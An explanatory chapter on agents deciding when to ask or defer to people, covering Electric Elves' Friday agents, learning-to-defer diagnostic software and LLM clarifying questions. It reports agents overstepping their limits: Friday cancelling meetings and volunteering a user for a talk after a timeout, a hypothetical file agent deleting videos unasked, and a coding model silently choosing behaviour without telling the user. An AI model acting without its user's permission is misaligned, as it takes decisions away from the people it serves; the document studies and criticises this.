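Each user had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. It tracked the user's location, partly by GPS, and could reach the user through a window on the office computer, a handheld computer or a mobile phone. If the user was running late for a meeting, Friday could reschedule it and notify the other users through their Fridays. It could also order lunch. To choose a speaker for a research meeting, the system held an auction in which each Friday could bid on its user's behalf, stating whether the user was able and willing to give the talk.

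According to *Electric Elves*, an early report on the project, the system began running around the clock on 1 June 2000. Ten people used it heavily until December.

Friday's most frequent and most difficult decision was whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than the agent, but asking before every meeting would have been a nuisance.

### A learned rule and a five-minute limit

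The first version learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do. A standard learning program, C4.5, turned the facts and answers into a decision tree, a branching series of tests that ends in an action. Friday also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. C4.5 used those replies to build a second tree, which chose between acting and asking.

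Early tests went well. But once Friday had asked, it waited for as long as the user took to reply. Colleagues turned up at the meeting and waited for news that never came. The team therefore added a time limit, so that Friday acted by itself after five minutes without a reply. This helped, but the system then made some dramatic mistakes:

- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
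- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- Another Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk he didn't want to give, again after the time limit.

The time limit led Friday to make the very decisions it had learned to leave to the user. It asked only about those decisions, then made them alone if the user did not answer within five minutes. The trees also contained no measure of harm, so Friday treated cancelling on the director like any other action. The Friday that postponed a meeting for about four hours in total was applying its learned rule correctly.

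Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 might in theory have learned to handle all this, but only with a very large amount of training data. To collect some of that data, the agent would have had to make mistakes such as cancelling important meetings.

### Planning for silence

Their replacement was the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence that specifies who gets the decision, for how long, and what happens if no decision comes. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait five minutes, then let the agent decide". The sequence can also include an action, D, that allows more time for the decision by changing the arrangement with other people, such as postponing the meeting by 15 minutes.

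The five-minute limit was already a strategy of this kind, but Friday used the same one whenever it asked. The new method compares strategies by their expected utility in each situation:

EU(strategy) = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density for a decision arriving at time t. Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, which depends on how likely whoever is in control is to be right and on how much harm a mistake would do. W(t) is the total cost of having kept everyone waiting until then. If the agent asks, waits until time T and then decides, the formula becomes:

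EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_user(t) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no answer by T) × [Q_agent(T) − W(T)]

The integral covers answers that arrive in time, and the last term covers the case where none does. LookOut's thresholds compare acting with asking only once and have no term for an unanswered question.

Suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's 6, and the user has a 0.3 chance of answering in any period. Waiting lowers the value of the outcome by 0.5 in the first period, 1.0 in the second, 1.5 in the third, and so on. Each period also gives the agent a 0.3 chance of getting a decision worth 4 more than its own, an average gain of 1.2. That gain exceeds the loss in the first and second periods but not in the third. The agent should therefore ask, wait up to two periods, and decide for itself if the user hasn't answered.

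The formula gives the same answer. After two periods, the total loss from waiting is 1.5, so the strategy is worth 0.3 × 9.5 + 0.21 × 8.5 + 0.49 × 4.5 = 6.84.

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6.00 |
| Ask, wait one period, then decide | 6.70 |
| Ask, wait two periods, then decide | 6.84 |
| Ask, wait three periods, then decide | 6.69 |
| Ask and wait until the user answers | 4.44 |

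Here it hardly matters whether the limit is one, two or three periods, but having no limit is worse than never asking.

The best limit varies a great deal with the situation. If the agent's decision is worth only 1, because it might cancel an important meeting, another period gains 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and the agent should wait five periods. If the user is out and has only a 0.05 chance of answering in each period, waiting gains 0.2 and isn't worthwhile even once. In the real system, users took about five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer and about an hour on a handheld. They took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. No fixed limit could suit all of these. The cost of waiting also depends on what else the agent can do, and it is lower for agents that keep working while a question is pending, as they do in the model of Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When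 Should AI Agents Ask?*

A large total loss from waiting doesn't by itself justify taking the decision back. If the loss in the example were 1.0 every period, the gain of 1.2 would always exceed it, and the agent should wait until the user answered. Scerri and colleagues reach the same conclusion whenever the loss per period doesn't grow and the chance of an answer stays constant. This matches the result for bounded deferral, where a message that loses value at a steady rate never needs a time limit.

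As with bounded deferral, it may be wrong to assume a constant chance of a reply, because a long silence can mean that the user has gone somewhere. If the chance in the example fell to 0.2 after one silent period, waiting another period would gain only 0.8 and lose 1.0, so the agent should decide sooner.

### Buying time

If the agent can also postpone the meeting after two silent periods, the strategy improves. Postponing annoys the other attendees, which subtracts 0.5, but it resets the penalty for waiting. The agent can then repeat the original plan, worth 6.84, for a net value of 6.34. That is more than the 6 it would get by deciding at that point, and it raises the value of the whole strategy from 6.84 to 7.01.

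But the same comparison holds after every two additional silent periods. If each postponement carries the same penalty, the agent should keep postponing until the user answers, much like the Friday that did so almost 50 times. Scerri and colleagues increased the penalty for repeated postponements and ruled out a fourth postponement. They also found that one long postponement was often better than many short ones.

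Postponing is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because extra time makes little difference if the user is very likely to reply soon or very unlikely to reply at all.

### Choosing an action in every situation

A fixed sequence can go out of date while the agent is following it, because a user who was at her desk when the agent asked may have left the building ten minutes later. The team therefore used a Markov decision process. This model lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each state, the probability of each state that could follow an action, and the resulting rewards and penalties. Standard algorithms then find the best action for every state.

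The example is small enough to solve by working backwards. At the start of the third period, waiting is worth −1.5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 5.7, so the agent should decide, which is worth 6. Waiting is worth more than 6 at the start of both earlier periods, so the agent should wait. Its value is −1.0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.2 in the second period and −0.5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 6.2 = 6.84 in the first.

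Friday's model had 2,800 states for each meeting. Each state included the user's location, the time until the meeting and whether the user had replied. The agent could ask, wait, postpone, cancel, or announce that the user would or wouldn't attend. In one policy that the algorithm produced, Friday asked the user and waited, then postponed the meeting by 15 minutes if the user hadn't replied by a certain state.

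### How it worked in the office

Over seven months the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings, from fewer than 20 for some users to more than 250 for others. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled. Friday usually made at least half of these changes without the user's input, and users made the rest.

Scerri and colleagues report that the new agents never repeated any of the four dramatic mistakes. When they erred, they typically handed a decision to the user a few minutes too early. Group members sent few emails about delayed meetings and ordered so many lunches through their agents that the owner of a local sandwich shop joked about marketing to computers.

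This is good evidence that the method removed the worst errors, but it doesn't show how good the agents' ordinary decisions were. The researchers were judging their own system in their own group, and they don't report how often an agent acted after getting no answer or how often it was then right. They also don't say how long the old version ran, so nobody can compare the two versions' error rates.

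The speaker auctions were a simpler case. In five of seven, the system chose the speaker by itself, once with only four bids from nine users. A person made the other two choices because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor. The costs and the pattern of bids varied so little between auctions that the team could replace the Markov decision process with three lines of code that waited and then decided. In a replay of three auctions, the two versions' closing times differed by at most 6% of the time available.

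Users also adapted to their agents. Some preferred to arrive at meetings a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because the system posted their location on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, a later paper with the same main title, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) count privacy, social norms and adjustable autonomy among the project's main lessons.

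### Tests of the model

The team also used approximate values for response times and costs to calculate what different strategies were worth in the office. These are four of the six cases they published:

| Situation | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 |
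| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 |

The user was an active participant in the small meeting and a passive one in the large meeting. In the last row, asking gains nothing because the user is unlikely to answer in time.

The enormous negative numbers come from assuming that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, which exaggerates the harm of a missed meeting. The ranking is more believable than the numbers, because waiting indefinitely also came last in the earlier example, which used milder penalties.

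Scerri and colleagues say that Friday's strategies matched these calculations almost exactly, if one ignores postponements at the beginning. That is a large exception, because Friday began with two postponements in four of the six cases. The simpler calculation left out one reason for postponing, which was to give the agent time to learn more before it asked.

The team generated random problems to see whether complex strategies were useful elsewhere. Each problem had between 3 and 25 possible decision-makers, who differed in how well they decided and how quickly they answered. In 70% of these problems, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did very little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable person and leave it there. When waiting did a lot of harm, it was usually best to give that person a brief chance and then take the decision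 back. The longer strategies were mostly useful between these extremes. The 70% depends on how the researchers generated the problems, so a designer can't use it to estimate how often a real agent would need a complex strategy.

Another experiment varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted the states in which Friday would ask the user. The count was highest when the penalty was moderate. If the penalty is small, Friday can postpone without asking because a mistake does little harm, and if it is very large, Friday can safely rule out postponing. The user's judgement is most useful between these extremes, where neither choice is obvious.

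### The right to decide after silence

The general formula allows for a user who makes poor decisions, but the version in Friday treated every answer as correct. If a user asked for 15 more minutes, Friday assumed she would arrive 15 minutes later. This may be reasonable for someone's own plans, although people are often too optimistic about when they will arrive. The assumption also affects how long the agent should wait for an answer. If the user's decision in the worked example were worth 7 instead of 10, waiting another period would gain only 0.3, so the agent shouldn't wait at all.

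The assumption that the person's answers are correct is weaker when the person can't see what the agents see. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) reports that human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse in simulations of disaster response, and concludes that agents should neither blindly accept nor blindly reject human input. *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009) therefore adds a way to plan for disagreement between person and agent. Wang and colleagues return to the simpler assumption in their recent model of AI agents.

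A more troubling assumption is that the agent may decide whenever waiting longer would do too much harm. In the formula, silence is only a missing answer. But a silent user may not have seen the question, may still be thinking about it, or may assume that nothing will happen without her agreement. The agent needs her permission to act after a time limit, even if acting has a high expected utility.

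Urgency makes this problem worse. As the team raised the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday at first asked in more states, then in fewer, until it acted alone even though its decisions were poor, because waiting for a reply was too risky.

Users could limit this authority by writing constraints, which took priority over expected utility. Some users banned their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and some required them to ask in particular situations. A user who knew she would always answer at her desk could forbid Friday from acting alone while she was there. The group wrote ten different constraints, which together removed 1,180 of 2,760 states from consideration in one version of the model. But no individual was able or willing to write all ten, and Friday was free to act wherever a user had written none.

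The file-tidying agent would need a stricter default. Suppose it asks for permission to delete some old videos permanently, and the user has gone to lunch. Normally, waiting longer does little extra harm, so the formula favours waiting. If the disk is filling up, the harm grows quickly, and the same formula may favour deleting the videos without an answer. A constraint against permanent deletion without approval would prevent that, and the agent could pause a large download so that the disk fills more slowly. For future work, Scerri and colleagues suggested letting the agent make a reversible decision that the user can overturn later. The agent could, for example, move the videos to an external drive, which would free the space and let the user bring them back after lunch.

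## Diagnostic classifiers that hand cases to a clinician

The Electric Elves agents treated their users' answers as correct, but a radiologist and a program checking the same X-ray for cancer can both be wrong. A program that hands over such a decision should therefore account for how often each makes mistakes. Early researchers studied only when a classifier should refuse to answer, without considering who would take the case afterwards.

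### The reject option

C. K. Chow worked out a rule for this in 1957, for machines that recognise printed characters, and analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and refusing to answer ("rejecting" the case) has a fixed loss c, such as the time a clerk needs to read the character. If the most likely class has probability m, then:

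expected loss of answering = 1 − m

answer if 1 − m ≤ c, or equivalently if m ≥ 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies the rule to two classes with c = 0.2. A program that looks for one disease should answer "yes" above a probability of 0.8, answer "no" below 0.2, and reject cases in between. It doesn't need exact probabilities, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer. If c is above 0.5, the program should never reject, because choosing the more likely of two classes is wrong at most half the time. Similarly, LookOut's question wasn't worth asking if it bothered the user too much.

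The rule, like LookOut's thresholds, depends on accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research in which the rule did badly when the estimates were far off.

Chow's rule also doesn't account for the accuracy of whoever receives the case. If the file-tidying agent can't tell whether an obscure system file matters, asking a user who has never heard of the file helps little.

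### Comparing the model with the expert

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, took the other decision-maker into account and called the approach learning to defer. The program hands over a case if:

model's expected loss > expert's expected loss + cost of asking

Take two cases with an asking cost of 0.05, where the loss is again the probability of error:

| | Model's error | Expert's error | Expert's error plus asking cost | Decision |
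|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.23 | Answer |
| Second case | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | Hand over |

The model should hand over the second case, even though it is more confident about that one, because the expert is much better at it. It should keep the first case, which is hard for both. Chow's rule can't produce this pair of decisions with a single value of c, since any value that rejects the second case also rejects the first. With c at 0.15, it rejects the first case and keeps the second, so the total expected loss is 0.23 + 0.12 = 0.35 instead of 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27.

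In Madras and colleagues' experiments, models that learned to defer were more accurate at every handover rate than models that only learned to reject. The best deferring models were also more accurate than either the decision-maker or an ordinary classifier alone.

The program still has to estimate the expert's error on a case the expert hasn't seen. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to learn this from a sample of the expert's past decisions. Their method trains a classifier together with a "rejector", which decides whether the classifier or the expert answers. The classifier can then specialize in the cases it will keep rather than those the expert handles better.

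### CoDoC

Hospitals usually can't retrain diagnostic software, because regulators approve it in a fixed form and the manufacturer owns the code. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues therefore built CoDoC, a separate program that uses only the software's confidence score for an image to choose between accepting the software's answer and sending the image to a clinician. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022), and Nature Medicine published the study in 2023.

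CoDoC learns from past cases, each recorded with the software's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It compares how well the software and the clinicians did at each score. In an invented example, 100 women have scores just above the software's cut-off for calling them back, and 10 of them have cancer. The software calls back all 100. Clinicians would call back 8 of the women with cancer and 20 of the others, so handing these cases to clinicians would miss 2 cancers but avoid 70 false alarms.

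Whether CoDoC should hand these cases to a clinician depends on how the designer weighs sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, against specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. If the two count equally and one woman in 100 has cancer, a missed cancer counts as much as 99 false alarms, so the software should keep the cases. If sensitivity has a weight of 0.2 and specificity 0.8, a missed cancer counts as much as about 25 false alarms, and CoDoC should hand them over.

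A small set of past cases contains few cancers, so many cut-offs may fit it equally well. CoDoC smooths the distributions of scores before comparing them. Smoothing made almost no difference with large sets, but with fewer than 1,000 cases it worked better than searching directly for cut-offs.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. The researchers also tested another manufacturer's software on US mammograms, and five commercial systems on chest X-rays from tuberculosis screening in Dhaka, where the decision was whether to send someone for a laboratory test. These are some of the results, with sensitivity first and specificity second:

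| Test | CoDoC | Clinicians alone | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK mammograms, handed to the full double reading | 68.3%, 96.9% | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| UK mammograms, handed to one reader | 64.4%, 96.5% | 62.7%, 92.8% | 64.9%, 93.9% |
| US mammograms, other software | 96.7%, 90.9% | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% |
| Tuberculosis, third manufacturer | 89.2%, 67.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% |
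| Tuberculosis, fifth manufacturer | 91.8%, 71.7% | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% |

In the first row, CoDoC matched double reading on sensitivity and had higher specificity, with 0.7 human readings per case instead of 2.1. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than double reading, but the table shows a fall from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women, which is about 20%.

Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading and needed only 15% of one reader's workload. This claim needs more caution because, although specificity was slightly higher (96.5% against 96.1%), sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, or about 13 more missed cancers out of 414. They count this as "non-inferior" because they allowed a margin of five points, which a screening programme might well reject.

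In the US result, which looks the most impressive, the gain in specificity is much more reliable than the sensitivities. The gain is based on thousands of healthy women, while the sensitivities are consistent with a test set containing only 30 cancers, of which CoDoC and the clinicians each found 29.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC improved three of the five systems. The other two were already much better than the radiologists. To check whether a more complex rule could have helped, the researchers allowed CoDoC up to ten ranges of scores in which to hand over cases and trained it on the test data. It still gained almost nothing. A hospital could run the same check before paying radiologists to review cases that the software handles better. The check only covers rules based on the confidence score, however, and a rule that also used the image might identify cases where the radiologist is better.

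All these results come from replaying old records. The radiologists had made their decisions in ordinary practice, without knowing that a program had declined a case. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical" in its announcement.

### Trials and deployments in screening

The large trials published since then tested simpler rules. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software rated the risk of each mammogram, then one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The trial randomised 105,934 women, and its main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening and the next one. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and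 1.76 with standard double reading, or roughly 82 women against 93. This shows that screening with the software was not meaningfully worse, but does not establish that it was better at preventing interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that using the software also reduced the reading workload by 44%.

MASAI is strong evidence for the whole routine, but weaker evidence for handing cases to a clinician. A person read every image, so the software never decided alone. The software also gave the radiologists advice, and the trial can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the routing.

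In a Spanish trial, Elías-Cabot and colleagues let software clear low-risk mammograms with no human reading, while two radiologists read the rest with its support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. This reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. The 31,301 participants also had the standard double reading, according to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, so radiologists could still find a cancer that the software had missed. This made the trial much safer and allowed a direct comparison of the two methods on the same women.

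Both trials routed cases by the software's risk rating, without estimating how well the radiologist would do, so they are closer to Chow's rule than to learning to defer. The software could reduce or skip human reading but, unlike the software in the CoDoC simulations, it couldn't call a woman back by itself.

Routine use in Germany suggests what might happen if software cleared normal-looking images on its own. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 461,818 examinations. Radiologists chose whether to read with the software, which labelled some images normal but left the decision to them. Among the 154,891 images labelled normal in the group read with the software, radiologists called back 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Clearing those images automatically would have missed the 20 cancers and spared the other women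 a recall. Some programmes might accept that, particularly if radiologists used the time saved to find more cancers elsewhere.

The German software also intervened after a radiologist's initial decision. If the radiologist judged an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

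Radiologists using the software sent 5.2% of the images it labelled "normal" for further discussion, while those working without it sent 5.1% of comparable images. The similar rates are reassuring, because earlier research on people who monitor reliable automation suggests that the label could make radiologists careless. But the radiologists weren't randomly assigned to the groups, and the rates don't measure how carefully anyone looked.

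### Changing experts, wrong estimates and limited time

The mathematics of learning to defer usually treats the expert as fixed. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), for instance, defines the expert as "a fixed predictor", which always gives the same response to the same case. Real radiologists differ from one another, get tired and improve with practice. CoDoC handled the differences between readers reasonably well. In a test on UK readers whose decisions it had not learned from, it improved every reader's sensitivity, specificity or both. But a test on old records can't show what happens if the work changes. After a year of seeing only difficult cases, a radiologist may be better at them or may have lost the sense of what an ordinary image looks like. Researchers are still working on experts who change, for example in *Online Learning-to-Defer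 with Varying Experts* (2026).

The rule also needs accurate error rates. If the expert's true error rate in the second case above were 0.09 instead of 0.02, handing over would have an expected loss of 0.14, and the model should answer instead. The software's own error rate can change too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 old mammograms from five British screening services, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new data differed enough that the researchers had to reset the software's thresholds. A hand-over rule based on the old scores would have needed the same correction.

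A limit on the expert's time is easier to include. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, included one when deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Their program chose the range of scores that gave the highest accuracy while handing over no more than a set share of images. They set that share at about 1%, which cut the images for human review from 109,000 a month to about 1,000 and, by their estimate, the work from 302 hours to 3. The saving is probably exaggerated, because 302 hours allows ten seconds for every image, although they expected easy ones to take one second.

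A designer can build the same limit into the learning-to-defer rule by raising the asking cost. In the two cases above, the expert would reduce the error by 0.02 and 0.10. If the expert has time for only one, an asking cost of 0.08 means that only the second is handed over. With more cases, the designer raises the cost until the number handed over fits the time available. This works for an average day, but a busy clinic also needs a plan for what happens while a case waits, which was the problem Electric Elves had to solve.

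### Telling people that the software declined

Bondi and colleagues also tested whether people judge an image differently when they know that software has deferred it. They recruited 198 people online and showed each one 80 images that the software would have deferred, chosen so that its predictions were right for exactly half. Each image came with no message, a note that the software had deferred, the software's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

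Participants were right 61.9% of the time with only the note and 58.4% with no message. The researchers think the note may have led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. When the software was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing. The software tended to be wrong on images that people also found difficult, so participants were least sure of themselves when the prediction was wrong.

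These accuracies are also far below the 96% that individual volunteers had achieved on a much broader set of images. The gap shows how misleading an expert's average error rate can be as an estimate for the cases that a program hands over. It isn't a fair measure of anyone's ability, because the participants were different people and the researchers had selected difficult images.

A medical experiment had a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in an online survey. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians first treated three patients without software. For the next six, a random half of the clinicians saw all of the software's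 predictions. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm. To imitate an imperfect system, the researchers also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those hidden.

For the conditions where the software had a potentially harmful prediction, the results were:

| | No software | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden, clinician told |
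|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Another possible reason is that the predictions still on the screen drew attention to the other conditions. This could explain the difference from the Serengeti experiment, which had only one question per image and so no other predictions.

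The survey always began with the patients assessed without software, which weakens the comparison with them. Missed treatment then rose by about the same amount in both groups, so tiredness or impatience could account for part of the rise. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, missed treatment rose by only two percentage points, compared with 13 points among the others. This suggests that tiredness doesn't explain the whole rise and that practice may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

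If the rise is real, it can reverse the decision to hand over. Suppose the software would miss 40% of the patients who need a certain treatment, and asking a clinician adds 0.05 to the expected loss. With the clinicians' original miss rate of 31%, handing over has an expected loss of 0.36, so the software should hand over the case. With the 42% they reached after being told that the software had deferred, the loss is 0.47, and the software should keep the case. A hospital that wants to use the rule should therefore measure its clinicians' errors on cases they know the software has declined, rather than take them from old records.

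## Language-model agents that must decide whether to ask

An agent built on a large language model (LLM) can ask a person for the one fact it lacks and then continue by itself, whereas a diagnostic classifier can only answer or hand over the whole case. Several research groups have recently returned to decision theory for a rule to determine which questions are worth a person's time.

### Missing facts and missing permission

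Suppose a user tells an agent to move the final report into the Archive folder, but the computer has two files called final_report.pdf, one in Downloads and one in Documents. The agent needs to ask a clarifying question. Before it permanently deletes a file from her Downloads folder, it needs to make a permission request, even if it has all the information it needs. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) uses examples like these to separate clarifying questions from permission requests, which most earlier tests of agents had merged.

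The kind of question matters once the user replies. In one of Pochampally's experiments, every question from an agent got the same answer, "Yes, go ahead with that action," which grants permission but doesn't tell an agent which of two files to move. The agents went ahead after 97.5% of 120 simple permission requests, 75% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information, and 33% of questions about timing.

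An agent still needs the user's permission even when she is very likely to agree, as with the unanswered questions in Electric Elves. Most of the new methods are based on value of information, a theory that deals with missing facts rather than missing permission.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain in the quality of a decision from learning something before making it. For a question, that is:

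value of a question = expected utility of the best action after the answer − expected utility of the best action now

The agent should ask if this value is greater than the cost of interrupting the user.

In the example of the two reports, suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the user means the file in Documents. Moving the right file has a utility of 1, and moving the wrong one has a utility of 0. If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to move the Documents file, which has an expected utility of 0.7. If it asks which file she means, it will certainly move the right one, so asking raises the expected utility by 0.3. If interrupting her lowers utility by 0.1, the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure, asking would add only 0.05, less than the 0.1 lost by interrupting, so it should just move the file.

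Suppose the agent has to send the report to a client, which makes the right file worth ten times as much. At 95% confidence the answer is worth 0.5, and the agent should ask after all. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" would get this case wrong because it ignores what is at stake.

LookOut gave its one question a fixed utility. Here the agent calculates the utility from the possible answers, so it can compare questions:

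| Question | Chance of "yes" if she means the Documents file | Chance of "yes" if she means the Downloads file | Chance of moving the right file after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the one in Documents? | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Is it the one for the client? | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| Do you need it today? | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0 |

The second question isn't worth an interruption cost of 0.1. The third is worth nothing because, although its answer shifts the probabilities slightly, the agent would move the Documents file either way.

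The third row shows why reducing uncertainty isn't enough to justify a question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty about the user's goal, and "Do you need it today?" reduces it a little. The paper avoids the problem by also requiring that a question improve how the agent then uses its tools.

### Estimating the value with a language model

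In a real task, the agent has to estimate the probabilities itself. One way is to use the structure of its actions. An LLM agent acts by calling tools, and each call has arguments, such as the destination and date of a flight. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) model the agent's uncertainty over the possible values of these arguments. They choose questions by the expected value of perfect information, which is how much the agent would expect to gain from learning an argument's exact value. No question about an argument can be worth more than this, so if learning the exact date doesn't justify an interruption, a vaguer question about the date doesn't either. They also penalize redundant questions.

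Suri and colleagues separate the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants from its uncertainty about its own predictions. The distinction is useful because the user can resolve only the first. They report that their agent covered 7% to 39% more of the ambiguous tasks than other methods and cut the number of questions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly has the agent score its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action.

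In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) have an LLM estimate the value of each question it could ask. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each possible multiple-choice or yes-or-no question, it predicts how likely each answer is. It then adds each imagined answer to the conversation and re-estimates the probabilities of what the user wants. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's value and asks the question with the highest result, or acts if no result is positive.

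They tested this on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, choosing a flight, and shopping online from requests with details removed. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The comparison methods asked a fixed number of questions or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold, and they tuned the number and the threshold for each task. The new method, which needs no tuning, did at least as well as the best comparison method in 18 of 20 conditions.

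The picture is less favourable when questions are expensive. These are the average scores for the two guessing games combined, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model:

| Cost of a question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asks nothing) |

The abstract reports gains of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings", but that gain comes from the middle row, and the method lost at the two highest costs. At a cost of 0.20, it did worse than never asking. With accurate probabilities this shouldn't happen on average, because the agent would ask only when the expected gain exceeded the cost. The model probably overestimated the value of the answers.

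Inaccurate probabilities are a general problem for this approach. Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diseases. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, followed four models through tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

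Looking only one question ahead can also make an agent stop too soon. If all 100 animals are equally likely, a guess is right 1% of the time. A yes-or-no question raises that to 2%, which adds 0.01 to expected utility. If asking each question reduces utility by 0.05, an agent following the rule guesses immediately. Yet seven good questions would identify the animal and reduce utility by a total of 0.35, leaving a net utility of 0.65.

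Another approach is to train a model on the results of whole conversations. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Pattie Maes from the 1997 debate, does this for image generation. It starts with a very detailed description of a picture, removes some details, and rewrites the rest as an ordinary request. A second model plays the user, knows the full description, and answers only what the assistant asks. The assistant's reward is the share of the missing details it recovers. The assistant also has to ask about the right things. For a picture of a family at breakfast, asking what wood the table is made of is probably a waste, unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

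In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image significantly better, with significantly fewer questions and in less time. This is stronger evidence than most of the research here because real people answered the questions. But the participants knew exactly what they wanted because they had a picture to match. Someone with only a vague idea of a picture might find the same questions harder to answer.

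### Agents that guess

Programming is a natural test for clarifying questions because a request often leaves decisions unstated. *ClarEval* (2026) gives the example of a request to "organize" some items. GPT-5 asked whether this meant sorting them and, if so, in which order. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder, asked about the items' structure and ID numbers before asking about the order. CodeLlama asked nothing and wrote code that sorted the items by ID in ascending order, without telling the user that it had made this choice for her.

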